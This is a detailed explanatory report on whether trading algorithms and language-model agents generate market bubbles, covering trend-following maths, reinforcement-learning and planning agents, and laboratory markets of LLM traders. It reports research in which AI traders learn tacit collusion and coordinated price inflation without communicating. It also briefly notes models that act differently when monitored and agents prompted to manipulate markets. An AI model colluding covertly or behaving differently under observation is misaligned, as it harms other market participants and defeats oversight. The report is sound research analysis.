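These six cases were chosen for their drama, though, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often automated trading causes collapses. The New York Fed's *Anatomy of flash events* defines a flash event as a move of at least five standard deviations followed by a breakdown in trading. If fast traders absorb a huge sale, there is no breakdown and nobody investigates, so the record leaves out the times when automated trading worked well. It also leaves out slow mispricing, because a price that programs push up over months does not reverse within minutes.

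Classifying crashes as "triggered" or "spontaneous" is also unreliable. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* classifies seven cryptocurrency crashes by whether price patterns gave a warning beforehand. It labels the October 2025 crash external and the April 2025 crash internal, even though both followed tariff announcements. A triggered crash can also look spontaneous when the trigger is private, as the fall of May 2022 would have without Citigroup's own records.

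## Do simulated trading programs produce bubbles without outside news?

Simulated trading programs can produce bubbles and crashes without news if enough of them expect price changes to continue. In a simulation, as in a laboratory experiment, the researcher can rule out outside causes. But the researcher also chooses the programs, so if most of them follow price trends, the simulation may show little more than the effect of that choice.

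### How much trend-following a market can bear

The simplest case uses the asset worth 60 and six programs with a fixed rule. In each period, every program forecasts the next period's price. The current price is the average forecast plus the dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05, as in the market that Saxena and colleagues ran with language models. The programs forecast before the current price is set, so the latest price they can use is the previous period's. Each program forecasts that price plus g times its last change, so a program with a higher g follows trends more strongly.

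If the price has always been 60, the last change is zero, so every program forecasts 60 and the price stays there. Suppose a rounding error lifts the price to 61 for one period. If g is 1.3, the programs forecast 61 + 1.3 × 1 = 62.30, and the price becomes (62.30 + 3)/1.05 = 62.19. The last change is now 1.19, so they forecast 63.74 and the price rises to 63.56. The table shows this market and two others over 20 periods. In the last column, two of the six programs are fundamentalists that always forecast 60.

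| Period | Six trend followers, g = 0.8 | Six trend followers, g = 1.3 | Four trend followers, g = 1.3, and two fundamentalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| 4 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 71.8 | 59.2 |
| 12 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 60.6 |
| 16 | 60.1 | 68.4 | 59.7 |
| 20 | 59.8 | 43.0 | 60.0 |

With six strong trend followers, the price climbs by a quarter, peaks at 75.57 in period 12 and then collapses without any outside trigger. At the peak, buyers need 3.78 to earn a 5% return. The dividend is only 3, so they need the price to rise by another 0.78. But the price rose by just 0.26 in the latest period, and programs that multiply this by 1.3 expect a rise of about 0.33. The price therefore slips to 75.14, and the programs begin to extrapolate the fall. By period 25 the formula would give a negative price, so a longer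 simulation would need a price floor.

To find the value of g at which such swings start to grow, write x(t) for the distance of the price from 60. The dividend cancels out, which leaves

x(t) = [(1 + g) × x(t−1) − g × x(t−2)] / 1.05

Suppose that x is multiplied by the same number, λ, every period. Substituting this into the equation gives

λ² − λ(1 + g)/1.05 + g/1.05 = 0

The product of the two solutions for λ is g/1.05. If g is above 1.05, at least one solution is larger than 1 in size, so the disturbance grows. If g is below 1.05, both are smaller than 1 in size and the disturbance dies out, although it may grow first, as it does when g is 0.8.

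Fundamentalists who forecast 60 add nothing to the average forecast's distance from 60. If trend followers are a share s of all traders, the right-hand side of the equation for x(t) is multiplied by s, and the two solutions multiply to s × g/1.05. The market is then unstable when

s × g > 1 + r

where r is the interest rate. With two fundamentalists among six traders, s is 4/6 and the threshold for g rises from 1.05 to 1.575. This is why the last column of the table settles down even though its trend followers are as strong as those in the column beside it. If half of the traders are fundamentalists, the threshold is 2.1. A minority of fundamentalists can steady a price, but no fixed share short of everyone is enough against arbitrarily strong trend followers.

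The size of the first disturbance hardly matters in an unstable market. If the error lifts the price to 60.01 instead of 61, every later deviation is a hundredth as large. But with g at 1.3, the swings grow by about 11% per period, so they reach the same size about 43 periods later. It is reasonable to say that these traders start the bubble, even though something has to move the price first. In a stable market, they can only amplify a shock for a while.

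This is a speculative bubble rather than a rational one, because the programs' forecasts are too low for most of the rise and too high throughout the fall, a pattern a rational trader would notice. Diba and Grossman's proof that a bubble cannot start late does not apply to traders who make such predictable errors.

### Traders who change their rules

People and firms tend to abandon a trading rule that loses money, so the share of trend followers should change over time. In 1998 William Brock and Cars Hommes published a model in which traders pick a forecasting rule by comparing recent profits. One setting controls how readily traders switch rules.

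In one version, the fundamentalist rule costs money to use because it requires research, while following the trend is free. The two rules forecast about equally well when the price is near fundamental value, so traders drop the fundamentalist rule. In the market above, with g at 1.3, the price becomes unstable once trend followers make up more than 81% of traders, which means five of the six. But traders who hold an overpriced asset do worse than they would with their money in the bank whenever its price rises too slowly. Once these losses outweigh the cost of research, traders return to the fundamentalist rule and the price moves back towards fundamental value. Research is then no longer worth its cost, and the cycle can begin again. Brock and Hommes used a slightly different trend rule, but the logic is the same. They showed that if traders switch readily enough, the price can fluctuate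 irregularly forever without any random events.

In the artificial stock market that Brian Arthur, John Holland and colleagues built at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s, each trader had a large collection of forecasting rules, and a genetic algorithm regularly replaced the worst ones with altered copies and combinations of the better ones. When traders revised their rules rarely, about every 1,000 periods, the price stayed close to what rational traders would pay. When they revised them about every 250 periods, they began to trade on patterns in past prices. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, notes that the market then produced temporary bubbles and crashes, along with clusters of large price swings.

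Dividends in the Santa Fe market varied at random, so it was never free of news. But both versions had the same kind of dividend and the same starting rules, and differed only in how fast the traders learned, so the bubbles must have come from how the traders adapted to one another. Faster learning also doesn't necessarily bring prices closer to value, because a trader who revises a rule quickly has less evidence for the change, and everyone else's rules are changing too.

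Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi's 1999 model is better evidence that trading amplifies news. In each period, news changes the asset's value by a random amount from a bell curve, so very large changes almost never happen. Trend followers copy one another's optimism or pessimism, and traders switch between following trends and trading on the asset's value. Extreme changes were far more common in the price than in the value, and the price became turbulent when the share of trend followers passed a critical level. Over longer periods, though, the price stayed close to the asset's value, and no large bubble was sustained.

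### Random traders

A market can work well even when its traders are very simple programs. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran an auction with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that made random bids and offers. They had no memory, made no forecasts, and were restricted only from trading at a loss. Prices moved towards the level at which supply equals demand, and the programs captured almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human participants did.

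A small example shows why. Suppose three buyers value one unit of a good at 90, 70 and 50, while three sellers have costs of 30, 50 and 70. The buyer who values it at 90 can make the highest bids and the seller with a cost of 30 can make the lowest offers, so these two are likely to trade early, at any price from 30 to 90. Once they leave, the others can only trade at prices from 50 to 70. The range of possible prices has narrowed although nobody has learned anything. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban on trading at a loss, prices no longer converged.

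The experimenter pays buyers in this auction a fixed sum for each unit, and they cannot resell it. They have no reason to consider what the next buyer will pay, so a rise in the price cannot attract more buying. In the market for the asset worth 60, by contrast, the forecast of the next price accounts for nearly all of the current price, 60 out of 63 before discounting. Gode and Sunder's result therefore shows that trading rules can substitute for intelligence when values are fixed from outside, but not that they can do so when people buy assets to resell them.

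John Duffy and Utku Ünver came close to testing this directly in 2006. They put programs that traded almost at random into the kind of asset market economists use with human volunteers, where traders can resell what they buy. The programs' offers leaned towards the previous period's average price, and the programs became less likely to buy as the end of the market approached. Prices rose above fundamental value and then crashed, much as they do with people, so traders need very little intelligence to produce a bubble if they base their offers partly on past prices.

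### Programs that learn to trade quietly

A fixed-rule trader extrapolates because a programmer wrote that rule, while a reinforcement-learning trader finds its own strategy. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table that estimates the profit from each action in each situation. After each trade, it moves the matching entry part of the way towards the latest result. If the entry for buying after a price rise is 2, the latest result is 5, and new experience has a weight of 10%, the entry becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. At first the program often tries actions at random, but as its estimates improve, it increasingly picks the action with the highest entry.

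Goldstein argues that simulation is the practical way to study many such programs at once, because no established theory explains how their combined behavior settles and no public data show which firms use which algorithms.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave several Q-learning programs private information about an asset's value. The market also contained a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and long-term investors who ignored information. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

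Speculators can earn more if they all hold back. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at 60 is really worth 66, and every share they buy raises the price by 0.1. If each buys 20 shares, the price goes to 64 and each makes 20 × 2 = 40. If each buys only 15, the price goes to 63 and each makes 15 × 3 = 45. But a speculator who buys 22.5 shares while the other sticks to 15 makes about 50.6, so something has to discourage cheating.

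Dou and colleagues found that two mechanisms sustained collusion, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the programs could detect cheating from the price. They learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed within a certain limit and to trade aggressively for a while if it went beyond. In the example, a program that cheats gains 5.6 once, then earns 40 instead of 45 for as long as the others punish it by trading aggressively.

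With a lot of random trading, the programs became cautious by mistake. Suppose that buying 20 shares would pay better than buying 15, but a run of bad luck lowers the table entry for 20. The program stops buying 20, so the entry never gets corrected. Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck, because when an entry is too high, the program keeps choosing that action and the lower earnings correct the entry. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence". At intermediate levels of random trading, the programs did not collude, presumably because the price was too noisy to expose cheating but not noisy enough to create the bias.

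This makes markets less liquid and prices less informative, but it does not create a bubble. In the example, the price responds too little to good news, stopping at 63 when the asset is worth 66. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the programs end up not trading aggressively, which benefits them in the long run.

### Programs that learn to inflate a price

The same three economists got nearly the opposite behaviour from programs that could plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with three important groups: positive-feedback investors, who follow trends; arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, but only within limits; and a small number of well-informed speculators, each large enough to affect the price.

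The speculators can make money by buying together, which raises the price and attracts the trend followers, and then selling to them. They can also do the reverse and push the price below its value. Without trend followers, the speculators would have nobody to sell to at an inflated price. If the arbitrageurs had unlimited money, they would push the price back as soon as it moved.

This plan is harder to sustain than quiet trading, and Dou identifies two obstacles. One is that the plan suits everybody at first but stops suiting them once the bubble is large. Suppose three speculators hold 10 shares each of an asset worth 60 and have driven the price to 90. Every share they sell lowers the price by 1. Each plans to sell 5 shares now, at 75, and 5 next period, at 60, for a total of 675. But if one sells all 10 now while the others sell 5 each, the price falls only to 70, and that speculator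 gets 700. The other two get 650 each. Speculators can foresee this temptation, and those who expect the others to give in have less reason to help inflate the price.

The other obstacle is that punishment is weak. In the quiet-trading scheme, the group can punish a cheat by competing away future profits. Speculators trying to build a bubble have less to threaten with if the bubble stays small. If one of them fails to buy and the price barely rises, the others have no inflated price to bring down.

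Dou first shows mathematically that coordinated bubbles can exist despite these obstacles, then tests whether programs find them. The programs in the earlier study used a basic form of Q-learning that only reacts to past results, while the new ones had planning modules that let them anticipate how a trade would change the market they faced later. The new programs learned to inflate prices and unwind together, again without communicating. Goldstein reports that their strategy resembles the earlier price triggers but is more complex. In the slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) describes the unwinding as a crash-like reversal.

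The two results differ partly because of the programs and partly because of the market. A program that only reacts has difficulty learning that a purchase that loses money today will become profitable after trend followers arrive. A program that plans can connect the early loss to the later profit. But planning would be of little use for this scheme in a market without trend followers, and Dou reports that the programs settle on destabilising strategies when feedback trading is strong.

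The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model also bought ahead of trend followers, but competition among them eliminated the opportunity to profit. Here a few large traders move the price as a group and share the profit. The planning programs therefore contribute more to the bubble than fast traders that only join a rise.

It is less clear that the programs can start a bubble without outside news. In the price path Goldstein shows, the asset's value first rises for a genuine reason. The programs then push the price above the new value and let it fall back. They amplify real news, in a way that looks very deliberate, and the crash needs no further news. Trend followers respond to price changes whatever the cause, so speculators could in principle start the same strategy with their own purchases, but this example does not show that.

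Planning programs may also make bubbles smaller. The American Economic Association's conference programme *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) includes a related paper by the same three economists. In their model, a bubble can last because arbitrageurs fail to attack it together, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory. AI arbitrageurs can learn to coordinate either on correcting the price or on riding the bubble and leaving together, depending on the market. Better coordination is dangerous only if riding the bubble is more profitable than ending it.

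Goldstein considers such experiments more credible than experiments on people, because AI agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory or a real market. This is reasonable for a Q-learning program, which would apply the same table in both, but less so for language models. Brunnermeier cites tests in which some of them changed their behaviour when given signs that somebody was monitoring them. Even for Q-learning, the doubt is usually whether the simulated market resembles a real one. Goldstein's programs trained alongside a fixed set of trend followers, and real trend followers who kept losing money to the same trick might learn to avoid it.

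The size of the table is another limitation. A program that distinguishes 10 price levels, 10 kinds of news, 10 sizes of holding and 10 possible orders has 10,000 entries to learn, and it must visit each one many times. A firm would be more likely to use a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) tests neural-network traders and notes that most of the research has relied on simple tables.

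### Withdrawals without bad news

Learning programs can also produce something like a crash without first inflating a price. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which Q-learning programs and language models both had to decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund or leave it in.

The decision is difficult because each investor does best by doing what most of the others do. Suppose ten investors each have 10 in a fund that will grow by 5%, but the fund has to sell assets at a 20% discount if anyone withdraws early. If one investor leaves with 10, the fund must sell assets worth 12.5 to pay them. The other nine end up with about 10.2 each, so staying is still worthwhile. If five leave, the fund must sell assets worth 62.5 and those who stay get less than 7.9 each, so leaving is better.

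Q-learning investors tended to act together and often made the same wrong choice, such as all withdrawing early. When the fund's assets could also fail, they withdrew more than the situation justified. The bias that produced artificial stupidity may help explain this, since a program that loses heavily once by staying may rarely stay again, and so never learn that staying is usually profitable.

Language models kept closer to what economic theory recommends. Their withdrawals rose gradually as the assets became harder to sell, instead of all coming at once. But they disagreed more about what the others would do, which made the group harder to predict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that language models are the safer choice if the main goal is financial stability. That conclusion covers only the decision to withdraw from a fund, and a run on a fund is different from a bubble. A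 trader that reasons well about when others will leave may use that skill to stay in an overpriced market a little longer.

### Programs that have lived through a crash

A program's effect on bubbles depends on its past experience as well as how it learns. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023) trained reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated stock exchange. Traders that had not encountered bubbles during training learned to follow short-term price trends and made later bubbles larger. Traders that had encountered them learned to trade on the asset's value, and they made bubbles smaller and sometimes prevented them.

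This is one of the more hopeful results because it shows that the same type of program can change the market when it has a different history. It is also relevant to the criticism that automated traders fail to stop bubbles, since a trader trained only in calm markets has had no chance to learn that a rising price can be a reason to sell.

The benefit may not last, because if experienced traders prevent bubbles, new traders train in a market without them and are again rewarded for following trends. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* suggests that this could produce a cycle of booms and busts as the memory of the last crash fades. Designers can keep a program from forgetting old crashes by leaving them in its training data, but a firm that judges the program on recent profits may prefer a version that never learned caution.

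### Did the modellers build the feedback in?

A sceptic can object that modellers build the bubbles into these simulations. This is clearly true of the six programs with a fixed rule, where the modeller picks g and the bubbles follow mathematically. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much trend-following produces a bubble and how many fundamentalists can offset it, but it cannot show that real traders are near that threshold.

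The objection partly applies to the planning programs too. Nobody told the speculators to inflate prices, but Dou placed them among investors who were certain to buy when prices rose. The programs learned to exploit a feedback loop that was already in the simulation.

Modellers usually answer that they can let the traders learn their behaviour. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) takes this approach, with traders whose behaviour is "learned rather than imposed". But it also rewards some of them for trading in line with recent price momentum, to imitate retail investors who chase good performance, and a program rewarded for following the trend will learn to follow it. The model still assumes trend-following, but the assumption is harder to see because it is in the reward rather than the trading rule.

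This complaint applies less to *Emergence from Emergence* (2025). Its traders differ in their preferences but choose from the same range of strategies and learn in the same market, and they develop different trading roles by themselves. Their interaction reproduces the frequent extreme changes and clustered volatility seen in real prices, but Lux and Marchesi's model had already reproduced both with hand-written rules. Neither feature amounts to a bubble, and a model can match these statistics for the wrong reason.

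A better answer is that trend-following can be the sensible thing to learn. A seventh program could join the six with g at 1.3, earning money for accurate forecasts but too small to affect the price. In period 5, the six forecast that the next price will be 67.07, and the actual price is 68.45. The seventh program would be wrong by 1.38 if it used their rule, and by 8.45 if it forecast the fundamental value of 60. It would be more accurate than the six if it extrapolated somewhat more strongly. A designer who rewards only accuracy will therefore get another trend follower, at least until the price turns.

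If everyone else in the market forecast 60, the price would be 60, and the same designer would get a fundamentalist. In both markets, the program learns to forecast what the traders around it forecast, so the results of learning depend heavily on the starting population and the training history. A simulation in which programs learn to chase prices and one in which they learn to trade on value can therefore both be correct.

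The traders in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* fit this account, since the same kind of program became a trend follower after one history and a value trader after another. The Santa Fe market also fits, because its price stayed near value when the traders learned slowly. These cases suggest that feedback can appear in simulations without modellers building it in, but they do not show how often it would appear among the programs that firms use. Brunnermeier considers agent-based models most useful for exploring scenarios and for stress tests, partly because results from a trained AI agent may change with its version, its instructions or the rules of the market.

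Researchers can also test the objection with language models, which nobody has to program or train to follow trends. *Dissecting AI Trading* finds that they chase rising prices anyway, and attributes this to the human writing they learned from.

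## Do language models trading with one another create bubbles?

Language models trading with one another can create bubbles without outside news. Some models produce large bubbles, while others keep the price almost exactly at fundamental value, and the same model can do either in very similar experiments. Even the largest of these bubbles have been smaller than the ones people produce when trading the same kind of asset.

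### Bubbles among human traders

In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the laboratory market that most later experiments copy. Participants traded shares for 15 or 30 periods. Each share paid a random dividend every period, and everybody knew the odds, so anyone could work out what a share was worth. For example, a share that pays 24 cents on average for 15 periods and then expires is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment. In 14 of the 22 markets, the price still rose well above the share's value and then crashed. Bubbles were less likely, but still occurred, when participants had traded in such a market before.

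Confusion explains some of the mispricing, because few people have come across a share that loses value on a fixed schedule. In 2012 Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl found that mispricing shrank when they described the asset as stock in a gold mine that was running out. But confusion and inexperience don't fully explain bubbles. Utz Weitzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that finance professionals also produce them, especially when a lot of new money enters the market. In 2021 Anita Kopányi-Peuker and Matthias Weber found that trading experience alone does not eliminate them.

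### Twenty copies of one model

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the value of a share stays constant. Each period, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, and 0.7/0.05 = 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout. Every trader starts with four shares and 100 in cash. In each period, the traders submit their orders together, and a program picks the single price at which the most shares can be traded.

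The researchers filled each market with 20 copies of one model and ran three markets per model. Before each round, every copy received the market's history and its earlier notes to itself. They also ran 19 markets with a total of 342 human participants. To compare the results, they averaged the squared gap between the price and 14 over all periods. A price that stays at 15 scores 1, and one that stays at 24 scores 100.

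| Traders | Mean squared error | Square root (typical distance from 14) | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 | Well below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
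| People (average price) | 429.8 | 20.7 | Large bubble |

When humans traded, the price averaged 31 and peaked at 102. Confusion about a declining value cannot explain this, because the value never changed and the participants' screens displayed the buy-back price. Plentiful cash may have helped push prices up. Traders started with 25 in cash per share, and interest and dividends raised that to about 147 by the last round. The language models had just as much money but mostly left it earning interest.

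The figure for GPT-3.5 is doubtful. In their appendix, Henning and colleagues give the model's average price as 16.48 and its highest as 20, which implies a squared error of about 7. Either way, its bubble was much smaller than the one in the human market.

Three mixed markets each had four agents from each of the six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, while the third had a bubble like those in human markets but with a lower peak. That bubble is not very surprising, since half of the agents ran on models that had already formed bubbles by themselves. No model gained much on average. Each model's agents finished with an average of between 669 and 690, and an agent that never traded would have finished with about 674.

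Companies replaced all six models long ago, so these results show how early language models behaved, not how current ones do.

### Chasing prices and riding bubbles

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui ran nearly the same market in April 2026 with fourteen models and 20 trading rounds. On average, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, but results varied widely by model. The squared error was 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and 106.0 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for DeepSeek V3. A tendency to form bubbles can disappear between successive versions of a company's model, as it did between the two Llama models, or grow, as it did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18.5) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (27.3).

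Adding steadier models did not always help. Llama 3.1 70B had a squared error of 99.8 in mixed markets, barely lower than when it traded only with copies of itself. Mixing halved GPT-4o mini's error to 53.2.

The agents expected recent price changes to continue. When the price had just risen by an extra 10%, their forecasts of its growth over the next ten rounds were about 4 to 6 percentage points higher. They followed trends much less strongly than the fixed-rule programs with g at 1.3. But this estimate is an average over all the models, and a market that stays at 14 has no price changes to extrapolate. The bubble-prone models may well follow trends more strongly than the average suggests.

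The agents also acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors, who often expect a rise and do nothing. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is because the model writes its forecast just before its orders, and what it has just written influences what it writes next. Strong forecasts therefore lead to strong demand. When bids exceeded offers in one round, the price tended to rise in the next, as Smith, Suchanek and Williams had found with people. The agents could then extrapolate from that rise.

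Ouyang and Sui also report a reluctance to sell at a loss, which economists call the disposition effect. An agent whose shares had gained value was about 4 percentage points more likely to place more sell orders than buy orders. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because the researchers treated the shares that agents received at the start as if they had been bought for 14. For an agent that had bought no other shares, a gain therefore meant that the price was above fundamental value, which is when a sensible trader sells. Ouyang and Sui adjusted for the agents' forecasts, but this does not fully remove the problem.

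To find out why the agents bought, Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model read each agent's plans and notes and score them from 0 to 1 on twenty possible causes of bubbles. When the price was above 14, the score for buying to resell at a higher price was 0.21 higher than at other times, and the score for following momentum was 0.18 higher. Many agents therefore seem to have known that the asset was overpriced but bought it to profit from the bubble, as hedge fund managers did in 1999.

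Agents whose plans leaned towards buying were about 20 percentage points more likely to be net buyers, so the notes were linked to the trades. But the DeepSeek model received the price and fundamental value along with the text, so it may have been more likely to label notes from a bubble as speculative. Ouyang and Sui also counted any price above 14, even 15, as a bubble.

### Changing the instructions

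Ouyang and Sui's strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the agents' instructions. For each of the twenty causes, they wrote one prompt that encouraged it and another that discouraged it, and gave the same prompt to every agent in a market. The table shows the results for seven of the causes. Ouyang and Sui describe these figures as scores for the agents' reasoning, but they are almost certainly average prices, because the scores cannot exceed 1. Without any extra prompt, the figure was 16.96.

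| Target of the prompt | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era has begun | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Copying the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Worrying about when others will sell | 16.79 | 16.94 |
| Fearing losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

If these figures are prices, the asset was overpriced by 2.96 without any prompt. A prompt about a new era nearly tripled the overpricing to 8.53, while one discouraging extrapolation cut it by three-quarters from the unprompted level, to 0.73. The lowest price, 14.09, came from a prompt that strengthened a bias by telling agents to fear losses, presumably because they would not risk getting stuck with an expensive share.

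Most of the forty prompts made no clear difference. Prompts about copying the crowd had little effect, perhaps because the agents could see prices but not one another's orders. Some of the successful prompts may have worked by pointing agents to the correct price. The prompt against momentum, for instance, told them to prioritize the constant fundamental value. Still, the dividends, interest rate and trading rules were the same in every version, so the agents' response to the wording must have caused the difference in price.

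### Obedient traders

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave GPT-4o agents different roles and let them trade through an order book. Agents told to be value investors bought below fundamental value and sold above it, while momentum traders paid more attention to recent price changes. The agents stuck to their roles even when this lost them money. In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira adds that the models do not care about money unless told to.

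This obedience could make bubbles last longer. The trend followers in Brock and Hommes's model change their rule after heavy losses, but an agent that follows its instructions despite losses will keep the same rule until its owner rewrites the instructions.

Lopez-Lira also tested whether the agents would correct a wrong price. The asset was worth 28, and trading began at either 56 or 14. The price climbed towards 28 within 15 rounds when it started at 14, but stayed far above 28 when it started at 56. The second result is evidence that agents may fail to stop a bubble, but it doesn't show that they start one, because Lopez-Lira had set the opening price.

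The difference between the two cases may come from the choice of agents. Two of the eight were instructed to be optimists and believe that the high dividend of 2.40 had an 80–90% chance of being paid, rather than 50%. At those odds, the asset is worth 40 to 44. There were no pessimists and nobody could sell short, so the optimists could hold the price up, as in Harrison and Kreps's model. When the price started at 14, their buying pushed it up toward its fundamental value.

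Lopez-Lira reports no repeat runs, and the result does not seem to be stable. A sample prompt in the same paper comes from a market that also opened at 56, where the price was 28 after one round and 29 after the next two.

One scenario in the slides began at fundamental value. Two agents had instructions to manipulate the market by posting messages, and four others had instructions that made them easy to influence. Within five rounds, the price rose from 28 to 30.80 and fell back. The agents created this bubble without outside news, but it largely followed from Lopez-Lira's instructions.

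### Why the experiments disagree

The same language model can produce very different results in similar markets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a squared error of 0.54 in Henning and colleagues' market and 18.5 in Ouyang and Sui's, while GPT-4o had errors of 0.79 and 27.6. The two markets had the same dividends, interest rate, starting portfolios and type of auction.

The instructions differed in an unexpected direction. Ouyang and Sui told their agents that the stock was always worth exactly 14. Henning and colleagues left their agents to work this out, but mentioned the buy-back price and warned against paying more than 14 near the end. They also told each agent that the other traders might not always make the best decisions, which could have encouraged speculation. Small differences in wording could matter, since adding a few sentences moved the price by 5 or more in Ouyang and Sui's tests.

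Memory is another possible reason. Agents in Ouyang and Sui's market saw only the last three periods, along with notes from the previous round, while Henning and colleagues gave theirs a longer history. An agent that sees prices of 15, 16 and 17 may notice only a trend, while one that also sees ten earlier prices of 14 can tell where the price started. No one has tested this by changing only the memory.

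How much a model reasons before it answers also matters, but the direction of the effect varies between studies. In the forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues, one model formed speculative bubbles in none of 40 runs without step-by-step reasoning and in all 20 runs with it. But Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 study by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning made models less willing to join a bubble, though it did not fully stop them from joining.

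Some of the disagreement may be luck. Henning and colleagues ran three markets per model, which is too few to show that a model doesn't form bubbles, because a model that forms them in half of its markets has a one-in-eight chance of forming none in three. Ouyang and Sui's price data cover about 170 markets, but they are spread across fourteen models and many combinations.

According to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey of the field, a simulation called TwinMarket reproduces cycles of boom and bust among language-model traders. But the simulation also gives the traders news and a social network, so something other than trading may start the booms.

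### Do the models recognise the experiment?

An economics student might recognise all of these markets. Dividing a dividend of 0.7 by an interest rate of 5% is a textbook exercise, and Lopez-Lira only doubled the dividend. The models' training text includes finance textbooks and accounts of Smith, Suchanek and Williams's experiment, which could bias the results either way. A model may trade at 14 by reproducing the textbook theory without understanding the market, or it may reproduce the bubble described in accounts of the experiments.

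Ouyang and Sui doubt that the bubbles are mere imitation. They point out that some patterns, such as excess demand predicting the next price, come from many agents interacting and not from any single answer. But twenty agents that each imitated a human participant would probably produce those patterns too. Ouyang and Sui also note that prompts changed the size of the bubbles in the expected direction, but a model imitating a speculator would also respond to prompts. Their best argument is that the models behaved so differently. If every model were reproducing the same textbook account, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 should not have differed so much. This rules out a single script shared by all models, but the two versions could still have reproduced different parts of the literature.

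A more convincing test would disguise the experiment or change the asset so that an answer recalled from training data would be wrong. None of these studies did so. Ouyang and Sui argue that the source of a bias matters little for financial stability, because the mispricing is the same either way. That is true inside the simulation but less helpful for predicting real trading. No textbook contains the correct price of a real company, and a model that trades near the correct price only when it can calculate it may not do so in a real market.

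Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a different classic experiment with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original, Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people who know only their own valuation of a good soon trade near the price at which supply equals demand. The 2026 version had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The price should have settled at $2.00, and six trades per round would have captured all the possible gains.

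By the fifth round, the models were trading further from $2.00 than people were. The typical gap was 3.5% in Smith's human market, 11.7% with GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% with GPT-5.4 and 28.1% with Gemini. Gode and Sunder's random programs also did better than the models in a similar auction. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent and often ran out of time, so they completed only two to four trades per round.

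Knowing about a famous experiment is therefore not enough to reproduce its result. This only partly answers the objection, because an agent in Smith's market cannot calculate $2.00 from what it knows, whereas an agent in the bubble experiments can easily calculate 14. The experiment also could not have produced a speculative bubble, because the goods were not for resale.

### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no published bubble experiment appears to have used models released in the second half of the year. The closest recent study, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini 2.0 model in September. The models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the models could see an estimate of it.

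The price followed the value more closely when there were more language-model agents. In markets without random traders, the average gap between the two was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. These agents avoided starting a bubble and also corrected mispricing, whereas Lopez-Lira's agents had failed to correct prices that were above the value. But the agents here had an easier task, because they could see the value and none of them were optimists.

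Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Misleading information from outside the market had led the agents to sell an asset that was already too cheap, which is the reverse of a bubble.

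## What happens when language models' forecasts set the price?

In a market where their forecasts set the price, some language models have driven the price of an asset worth 60 above 900 without any outside news. Others forecast 60 in every period and kept the price there. When Saxena and colleagues put both kinds of model in one market, a bubble formed in about half of the runs. These bubbles are far larger than those in experiments where models place orders, partly because of how this market works.

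### Six forecasters and a formula

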